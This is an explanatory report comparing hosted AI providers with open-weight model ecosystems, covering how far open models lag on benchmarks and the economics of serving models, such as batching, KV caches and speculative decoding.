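# The engineering advantages of hosted AI providers over open-source model ecosystems

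## What hosted providers and open ecosystems build, and what a lasting advantage would be

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Answering a user's request requires running the model on expensive hardware, and most users leave this to a hosted provider, an organisation that runs models on its own or rented machines and sells access. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text (roughly a short word or part of one) that a model takes in and puts out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are hosted providers whose best models are closed, meaning that customers can reach them only through the developer's own products, its API (the interface other programs use to send requests) or licensed cloud platforms. Other developers, many of them Chinese, make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A loose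 ecosystem of software projects and hosting companies has developed to run them.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The engineering around the models is less visible. It includes the systems that serve one model to many people, the software that lets the model edit files and run programs, and the tests that show whether a change helped. People in the industry disagree about how much of an advantage this engineering gives hosted providers and how much of that advantage lasts once others start copying it.

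### One coding request, layer by layer

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, traces how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request that a developer types in a terminal, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

Codex is a harness that runs on the developer's own computer. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages the text it receives and runs its action loop. *How Claude Code works* uses the word in the same sense for Anthropic's rival product. The harness combines the developer's one-line request with standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any rules the developer has saved and the current directory, then sends it all to OpenAI's API. A server there puts the pieces in order, adds its own system message and turns the text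 into tokens.

Next, the inference engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the trained model on hardware, processes the request in two stages. Prefill processes the whole input, and then decode produces the output one token at a time. The engine stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The engine is the first part of the system to use the model's weights, which are the numbers that the chips multiply.

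Before producing a diagram, the model outputs a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the API. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single task before the model outputs a final message with no tool call.

The layers depend on each other more than their order suggests. Each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, so the server can reuse computation it has already done. Bolin's team once had a bug in the harness, which runs on a laptop, that listed certain tools in an inconsistent order and made the data centre redo some of that computation.

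On the closed service, OpenAI builds all of this. But it also publishes the harness's source code, and users can point Codex at any other server that implements the same API. The developer with the README could therefore keep Codex and replace everything underneath it. However, another host has to supply its own way to compress conversations that grow too long. Codex calls an OpenAI server to do this, and the result includes an encrypted block that the harness cannot read.

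For an open stack with every layer named, there is Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta supplied the weights and has a harness of its own, Muse Code. Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten and several other companies sold access to the model from the first day. The engines that can run it include vLLM and SGLang, both community projects. A user who wants no host at all can run it at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for any one token. (This is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through a few of many parameter blocks.)

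### Open weights, open-source software and self-hosting

Writers on AI often treat "open" as one property. It is at least two, and neither settles whose machines do the work.

Open weights give users a model's trained parameters. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-source model as one that also comes with its training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the training. Few developers release all of this, though the research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The inference engines vLLM and SGLang, by contrast, are open source in the ordinary sense, with public code and many contributors.

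Self-hosting is a choice about hardware, so a company that rents Moonshot's Kimi K3 from Fireworks uses an open-weight model without hosting it. xAI serves proprietary models but contributes to the open engines, according to *LLM Engines*, a 2025 guide from Modal, which rents out computing capacity. DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known open-weight developer, is also a hosted provider. In August 2026 it raised its list price for output tokens between 2.3 and 4.6 times, by Mozilla's figures, but customers could switch to another host that runs the same weights.

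When a model's developer serves it, the developer is a first-party host; another company serving the same open weights is a third-party host. With those terms the main names fall into place:

| Name | Weights | Role in serving models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open, under the permissive MIT licence | First-party host |
| Moonshot AI | Open (Kimi K3), under a custom licence | First-party host |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | Open (GLM series) | First-party host |
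| Meta | Open (Muse Spark Open) and closed (Muse Wonder) | First-party host |
| OpenAI | Open (gpt-oss) and closed (GPT series) | First-party host |
| Anthropic | Closed (Claude) | First-party host, also through licensed clouds |
| Fireworks AI | Serves other developers' open weights | Third-party host |
| vLLM | None | Open-source engine, which hosts and self-hosters run |

Meta and OpenAI offer both proprietary and open models. Meta's proprietary Muse Wonder is more advanced than its open-weight Muse Spark Open, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). OpenAI also reserves its most capable models for its own service.

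### The 2023 memo and Amodei's reply

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). A moat is the investor Warren Buffett's metaphor for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. The document leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They added that it was one employee's opinion and that they did not share it.

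Sernau wrote weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked. By then, outsiders had trained LLaMA to follow instructions, shrunk it to run on a laptop and built chatbots from it that many testers rated no worse than ChatGPT, often for a few hundred dollars or less. Much of this relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. These add-ons can be combined, so one person's improvement can build on another's. Sernau expected many cheap improvements to add up to more than a large company could achieve by retraining giant models. He wrote that Google had "no secret sauce" and did not expect secrecy to help, because its researchers kept leaving for other companies and took what they knew with them.

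Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the opposite on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025, though he was not answering Sernau directly (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). The host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked what would happen if open models became good enough for customers to switch to them. Amodei called open source a "red herring." He argued that nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code, so the usual benefit of many people building on each other's work does not carry over well. He also said that big models are hard to run. When Kantrowitz objected that an open model would be free, Amodei replied that it would not be, because "someone has to make it fast on inference."

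Amodei put it more gently in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 set off a dispute in Washington over restricting Chinese open models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In a statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

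That exception has grown since Sernau wrote. His examples were mostly models of around 13 billion parameters, which a hobbyist could adapt in an evening. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, over two hundred times as many, and is too large to run on a laptop. Developers also seem to find running open models harder than choosing them. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, they put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to tooling. When asked about obstacles, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs and 17% named weak model performance.

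Still, Amodei's first reason doesn't fit well with his second. Outsiders cannot read weights, but they can read an inference engine, and much of the work of making a model fast is done there. The old open-source pattern holds up rather well for these engines. Modal compares vLLM and SGLang to Postgres, the free database that many companies improve together because none of them gains much by building its own. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) that vLLM supported Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published its weights, and that Fireworks, Together, Modal and Baseten soon began serving it. Same-day support does not mean that a model runs as cheaply as its developer could run it. But Amodei's "someone" turned out to be several hosting companies and an open-source project to which firms such as Red Hat contribute.

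### Renewal against copying

A provider's engineering can still give it an advantage even though others copy it, sometimes quickly. The advantage lasts if the provider renews it faster than others copy it, or if it depends on something others can't get by copying.

In an invented example of the first case, a hosted provider and an open stack both start out paying $1.00 to process a million tokens. The provider cuts its cost by 20% every two months, and open projects reproduce each cut six months later.

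| Month | Provider's cost | Open stack's cost | Provider's cost as a share of the open stack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 100% |
| 6 | $0.51 | $1.00 | 51% |
| 12 | $0.26 | $0.51 | 51% |
| 24 | $0.07 | $0.13 | 51% |

From month 6 onwards, there are always three cuts that the open side has not yet copied, so the provider's cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the open stack's. This advantage persists even though no single cut stays secret for more than half a year. In general, if each cut removes a fraction *r* of the cost, the provider finds a new one every *T* months and the open side takes *L* months to copy it, the ratio of the provider's cost to the open stack's settles at about (1 − *r*) to the power *L*/*T*.

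The provider's advantage therefore depends on both how often it finds new cuts and how quickly open projects copy them. If open projects learned to copy within two months, the provider would be only one cut ahead, and the ratio of its cost to the open stack's would rise to 80%. If the provider ran out of ideas, the ratio would rise to 64% after two months, 80% after four, and 100% after six. The ratio can also overstate the provider's advantage for customers with a fixed workload. Assuming that prices follow costs, someone who processes a fixed million tokens saves 49 cents by choosing the cheaper system in month 6, but less than 7 cents in month 24. Someone who spends a fixed budget on tokens still gets nearly twice as many from the cheaper system throughout.

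Real cuts are less even than the steady 20% in the example. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*, from June 2026, is about private optimisations that saved OpenAI more than half its inference cost, slightly more than the example's three outstanding cuts combined. Some cuts are also limited because inference engines already run close to the limits of the hardware. Modal estimated that this leaves room for a speedup of two or three times at most unless the underlying algorithms change. Five cuts of 20% amount to a threefold saving, so at the example's invented pace a provider would use up that room in ten months. It would then need new algorithms, new model designs or new chips to stay ahead.

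The example leaves out discoveries that start on the open side. These do little to close the gap, since a closed provider can adopt them from public repositories. The provider's own discoveries reach the open side only when it publishes them or, as Sernau pointed out, when staff leave.

The second kind of lasting advantage is computing capacity, which a company cannot get by copying a published method. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It had the model and knew how to serve it, but it did not have enough machines. Releasing the weights was a partial solution. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), expected it to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. But those companies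 then collect the fees for serving the model, which may be why Moonshot's licence, according to Lambert, requires a separate agreement from inference services with revenue above $20 million. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has the same condition.

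## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The model is the easiest part of a hosted service to compare, because anyone can give the same test to an open-weight model and a closed one. Researchers express the difference as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The lag resembles the copying time *L* in the earlier example, though an open-weight developer may reach the score by different methods. Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the lag was measured.

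### The threshold method

*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag most explicitly. It is by the team that runs WeirdML, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made of unusual machine-learning problems. For each benchmark, the team sets a series of score thresholds, usually 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. Each threshold gives one measurement of the lag, which is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it.

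OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering, and it passed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same ones. The clocks had run for 130 days, or about 4.3 months. (If the same two models start and stop several clocks on one benchmark, the team counts only one of them.)

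The 4.3-month lag can be dated to either September 2024 or January 2025. The first date gives a forward-looking lag, the time someone who saw o1-preview then would have waited for an open equivalent. The second gives a backward-looking lag, because the best open model in January 2025 matched what closed models could do 4.3 months earlier. Most people want to know the forward-looking lag for today's models, but nobody can calculate it yet because open models haven't matched them. Using only the recent closed models that have been matched would make the lag look too short, since those are the ones open developers matched quickly. The team therefore dates each lag by the open model's release.

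The threshold method can record several lags of different lengths for one new open model. Suppose that closed models first passed 50% in January and 60% in May, and that the first open model to pass either threshold scores 62% in September. The method records lags of eight months and four months. Measuring only from when a closed model first scored 62% gives a lag of four months or less. A reader of the study noticed this effect when Kimi K2.5 appeared in the data with a lag of about ten months. The team replied that K2.5 was less than ten months behind the frontier, but that it had passed a threshold closed models had passed about ten months earlier.

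Few benchmarks include every major model, so the first model recorded passing a threshold may not be the first that could have. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether an untested model would have changed the result much. They discarded the doubtful cases but overruled Claude on some they thought worth keeping, which left about 110 measurements from 17 benchmarks. Some bias remains because the first model past a threshold has often had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

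### Two to six months on general indexes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best open and closed models since January 2023, measuring how long open models took to match each score that closed models had reached. Open models took 3.5 months on average, though the estimate was uncertain: its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. The difference in score on any given date averaged 7 points. The gap sometimes nearly disappeared, as in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

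In May 2026, Epoch AI measured again and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient because Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

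The rise in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and Epoch had also changed how it calculated the average.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure for the lag, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

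Neither model had changed in those 29 days. A backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until a better open model arrives, and then it drops, so it is smallest on release day. If a model starts 64 days behind and the next open leader arrives 60 days later, the lag averages 94 days over that period. Epoch averaged over every day, which accounts for some of the difference between its four months and Raschka's two.

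Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend in the lag. Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by 71 days, DeepSeek R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95. The figures also show how much open-weight models depend on Chinese developers. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. When the WeirdML team excluded all non-Chinese open models, its results since July 2024 barely changed.

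### Longer lags on private tests

*How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models now trail by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private.

Public test questions can get into a model's training data. Developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score without improving the model as much at other work. The team suspects that open-weight developers do some of both. It also speculates that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, because even private tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because the big closed developers learn from more business customers.

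Epoch also found a gap between open-weight and closed models in a small trial, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

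However, some of the extra lag on private tests may come from how the tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts that promise not to store data, and a faulty host can lower a model's score. The team also found two private benchmarks that may favour closed models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. For ARC-AGI, testers send the puzzles to the developer's servers when the model is closed, but to outside hosts when it is open. Any leak would raise closed models' scores, so the lag would be measured from too early a date.

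The public results have problems too. An audit written by Claude Opus and edited by the team found that only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, had scores from one independent tester who ran every model the same way. Many of the rest rely partly on scores that developers reported for their own models. Still, bad hosting would have to be widespread to cause an error of several months on every private test. Someone with an unusual task should probably expect a lag closer to the private figure than to the public one.

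### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and, since 2025, agents. In their account, each era starts with an advance by a closed developer, and others then work out how it was done, sometimes through distillation (training on the closed model's outputs). For each era, they averaged results from benchmarks of that time into one score and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. OpenAI's o1 opened the reasoning era, and an updated version of DeepSeek R1 matched it in May 2025, after 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 opened the agent era in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

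The WeirdML team, by contrast, found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

The two groups largely agree about the present lag but disagree about how long open developers took to match o1. SemiAnalysis's latest catch-up times are 4.8 and 6 months, and the WeirdML team's current figure for public tests is four to six months. On some thresholds, R1 matched o1 in 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis's combined score, R1 fell 12.1 points short, and only the May update closed the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis by the WeirdML team, reports that no open model had matched o1 on WeirdML alone after 11 months. A lag of five or six months today is an increase if the starting point is 4.3 months, but a large improvement if it is 8.5 months.

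That can't be the whole explanation, because the WeirdML team saw the lag grow on both its private and public tests, and no benchmark belongs to both sets. The result also depends on which advances are counted. SemiAnalysis measures one catch-up time per era, starting from the era's first closed model. By the time the updated R1 matched o1, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but SemiAnalysis's measure leaves out the time open developers needed to match those models. The threshold method counts every advance that an open model later matches. Open developers could therefore be getting faster at reproducing the first model of a new kind but slower at matching later improvements. Those improvements now come more often. By SemiAnalysis's count, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning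 era.

The result also depends on which model marks the start of an era. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests, but the analysts started the agent era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Catch-up time fell by 44% between the last two eras if measured from Opus 4.5, but by 29% if measured from GPT-5.2. Three eras also provide only two changes in catch-up time from which to infer a pattern.

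*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easily a trend line can mislead. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, took Artificial Analysis's main index, on which open models' lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extended the trend until the lag reached zero. That gave the date in the title, which was then about six months away. Dborin didn't believe it, and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm. Their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's figure for the best open model's lag was 93 days.

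Mozilla also fits trend lines for open and closed models to data on the length of task a model can complete. The data come from the research group METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's fit puts open models about 4.4 months behind. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means a factor of 2 to the power 4.4/5.5, or about 1.74. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage about seven hours, so a customer whose tasks take an afternoon may not notice the difference.

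In the same fit, the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's exercise suggests that this estimate is unreliable.

### Different lags for the same model

Much of the disagreement disappears when different testers examine one model. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good case, because two government bodies tested it as well as SemiAnalysis. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The other is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

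| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar score | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, combined score for agent tasks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (GLM-5.2 scored higher) | 6 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
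| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The testers' results agree well when they measure similar things, but differ more between short tasks and long ones. Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. One of its long tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

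DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was five months behind closed models on AISI's narrow tasks. CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate as six to seven months. The two findings are compatible because AISI counted back from each open model's release, whereas Epoch counted back from October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart reported that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these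 scores rest on only a few tests.

Outside coding and cybersecurity, results are less consistent. On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla collected results for Kimi K3, many of them from the developers. K3 came first in blind votes on website code and was within half a point of OpenAI's Sol on terminal tasks. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual Elo formula means losing about 63% of direct comparisons.

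### What a lag leaves out

A model's test score depends on its weights, the server and the test harness, so changing the set-up alone can move a model past a threshold. A reader of the WeirdML team's study pointed out that CAISI had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% on ARC-AGI-2, while the benchmark's official result was about 69%. The team had left out CAISI's results for this reason. AISI ran open models through third-party hosts, made no special effort to maximise their performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do.

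Harnesses can also make users' experience of a model differ from its benchmark score. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined measure, but Cloutier and colleagues write that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They give two reasons: Anthropic has built better products around its model, and benchmarks are a poor proxy for real work.

Some scores for closed models are scores for a whole product. The rankings that Mozilla reproduces list Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol "as deployed systems with fallbacks", so another model may have answered some of the questions. An open-weight model's score usually comes from one set of weights. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between services, but it is a less reliable measure of who has trained the better model.

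Every lag is also measured from the day a closed model became public, although its developer had the model earlier. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short because leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models. SemiAnalysis counts 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. The firm assumes that training of Anthropic's Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If the gap was the same for Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 64 days to 178, minus any time Moonshot spent preparing its own model for release. A lag counted from public release measures how long customers wait for an open alternative, but it probably understates the closed laboratories' lead in research.

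The open model's release date is also ambiguous. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November. Measuring to the earlier date shortens the lag from 64 days to 52. Moonshot had matched Fable 5.1's score by then, but for another 12 days it was the only company that could sell access to the model.

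## Why serving many users makes each answer cheaper

Once Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, any company with enough hardware could serve the same model. Each company's cost per token would differ, because it depends heavily on how many requests a machine handles at once. While a model writes an answer, the chip spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users.

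### What limits prefill and decode

In prefill, the engine already has the whole prompt, so it can process the tokens in parallel. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

Decode produces tokens one at a time because each new token depends on the one before it. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight of a dense model (one without experts), and it does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, therefore limits the speed of decode. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculated the effect on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. With 16-bit weights, decoding for one user takes about one operation per byte read, but the H100 could do about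 295 in the same time, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

Batching puts that capacity to use. The engine runs one decode step for many requests together, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short prompts:

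time per step = the larger of *pN/B* and 2*Nb/C*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the operations the chip can do per second and *b* the number of requests in the batch. The first term is the time spent reading weights, which doesn't depend on *b*. The second is the time spent on arithmetic. Dividing the time per step by *b* gives the chip time per token.

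A hypothetical model has 40 billion parameters of one byte each. It runs on a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second, does 4 quadrillion operations a second and rents for $4 an hour. Generating each token requires reading all 40 GB of weights, which takes 5 ms, so a lone user gets 200 tokens a second.

| Requests sharing each step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
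|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 200 | $5.56 |
| 8 | 5 ms | 1,600 | $0.69 |
| 64 | 5 ms | 12,800 | $0.09 |
| 250 | 5 ms | 50,000 | $0.02 |
| 500 | 10 ms | 50,000 | $0.02 |

With 64 users, each one still gets 200 tokens a second and pays about a sixty-fourth of what a lone user would. But the savings stop growing at 250 requests, where reading and arithmetic take equally long. Erdil calculates this point as *pC*/2*B*. Beyond it, a larger batch slows everyone down without lowering the price, so the company is better off starting a second chip. In this simple model, a service with a million users decodes no more cheaply than one that can keep a single chip busy with 250 requests.

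Prefill gains much less from serving many users at once. On the same chip, it costs about 2 cents per million tokens even for a single user, as long as the prompt is longer than a few hundred tokens, because the prompt's tokens already share each read of the weights. This is one reason providers charge more for output than for input.

### The cost of long contexts

The example leaves out the KV cache, which the chip also has to read at every decode step. For each token of text, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up what came earlier. Singh gives the size of the cache as

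bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

where the heads are the parts of a layer that do the looking up. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it stores each number in 2 bytes. That comes to 327,680 bytes per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB.

Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache. Suppose all 64 users in the example have 10,000 tokens of context, and the model's cache is half the size of Llama's because it stores each number in one byte. The chip then reads 105 GB of caches and 40 GB of weights at each step. A step takes 18 ms, each user gets 55 tokens a second, and the cost rises from 9 to 31 cents per million tokens. A lone user with the same context would pay $5.78, so sharing still cuts the cost, but by a factor of 18 rather than 64.

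Model developers have therefore worked hard to shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, needs about 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B (Zhao, Deng et al., *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, with a million tokens of context, its V4 Pro model uses 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did. By September 2026, the company had reduced the main cache to 890 bytes per token by having layers reuse each other's entries and storing most numbers in 4 bits (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). At that size, the 64 caches in the example would take up less than 1 GB, and the cost would fall back to about 9 cents.

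These savings come from the model's design, so a third-party host running the same weights gets them too, once its engine supports that design.

The cache also takes up memory, which limits how many requests fit on a chip. An engine that reserves room for the longest possible answer can waste 60% to 80% of its cache memory. Singh reports that allocating memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, cuts the waste to under 4%. The open-source engine vLLM allocates memory this way.

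### Keeping the batch full

Requests arrive at different times, and some answers are much longer than others. Suppose a batch has 63 answers of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. If the engine waits for the longest answer before it starts new work, it runs 1,000 steps and produces 7,300 tokens, when the 64 places in the batch could have produced 64,000. Continuous batching avoids this waste by replacing finished answers with waiting requests after every step. This requires a queue of requests, which a busy service has but a small team often lacks.

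Codex uses prefix caching to reuse earlier computation when it resends a conversation. Prefix caching also works across users whose requests begin with the same text, such as a product's standing instructions. It saves arithmetic in prefill but takes storage, and the chip must still read the loaded cache during decode. DeepSeek keeps the main cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. A second, smaller cache covers only the most recent text, and users seldom need it again after a few minutes. DeepSeek moved this cache to a pool of ordinary memory and recomputes a short stretch of text when an entry has expired. With this change and the compression, V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth as much long-term storage as the previous Flash model.

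Speculative decoding uses spare computing capacity to generate text faster. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking four tokens together takes little longer than producing one, because the chip reads the weights only once. The engine accepts each predicted token with a probability that depends on how likely it was under each model. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the remaining predictions. Erdil notes that the output has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone.

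With an acceptance rate *α* and *k* guesses per round, Erdil's formula for speculative decoding gives an average of (1 − *α*^*k*)/(1 − *α*) tokens per round. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for Llama models. At 80%, four guesses yield an average of 2.95 tokens. If the small model takes 0.5 ms per guess and the large model takes 5 ms to check all four, each token takes an average of 2.4 ms instead of 5 ms. In Erdil's full model, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token.

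A lone user can benefit from speculative decoding as much as a large service, and perhaps more. With 64 users and four guesses each, the example chip must check 256 tokens in every pass, but it runs out of spare arithmetic capacity at 250 tokens.

Prefill and decode also interfere with each other when they share a chip. The example chip would need at least 2 seconds to process a 100,000-token prompt, and if it did so without interruption, the other 64 users would get no new text for the length of 400 decode steps. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek runs the two stages on separate groups of machines, so it can size each group for its own work. But it must then send the cache from one group to the other. At 164 KB per token, the cache for that prompt is 16 GB and takes a third of a second to send over a link of 50 GB per second. At 890 bytes per token, it takes about 2 ms.

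V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Agents read far more than they write, so DeepSeek arranged the layers to let most prompt tokens skip the upper half. Other hosts can download this design, as they can the smaller cache. But to run prefill and decode on separate machines, a host also needs enough traffic to keep both groups busy.

### Mixture of experts raises the traffic needed

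Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which need far more simultaneous requests than dense models to get the full benefit of batching. In a model with 256 experts per layer that uses 8 for each token, a lone user's token makes the chip read 8 experts in each layer, or 3% of them. A batch of 64 tokens requires 512 expert selections per layer, so each expert processes an average of two tokens.

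Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch of *b* requests uses is 1 − (1 − 8/256)^*b*, if tokens are routed to experts evenly and at random. A batch of 64 requests uses 87% of the experts. The machine then reads 28 times as much expert weight as it would for one user and produces 64 times as many tokens. The reading per token therefore falls by a factor of only 2.3, compared with 64 for a dense model. For each expert to process 64 tokens at a time, the service needs 2,048 requests in the same step.

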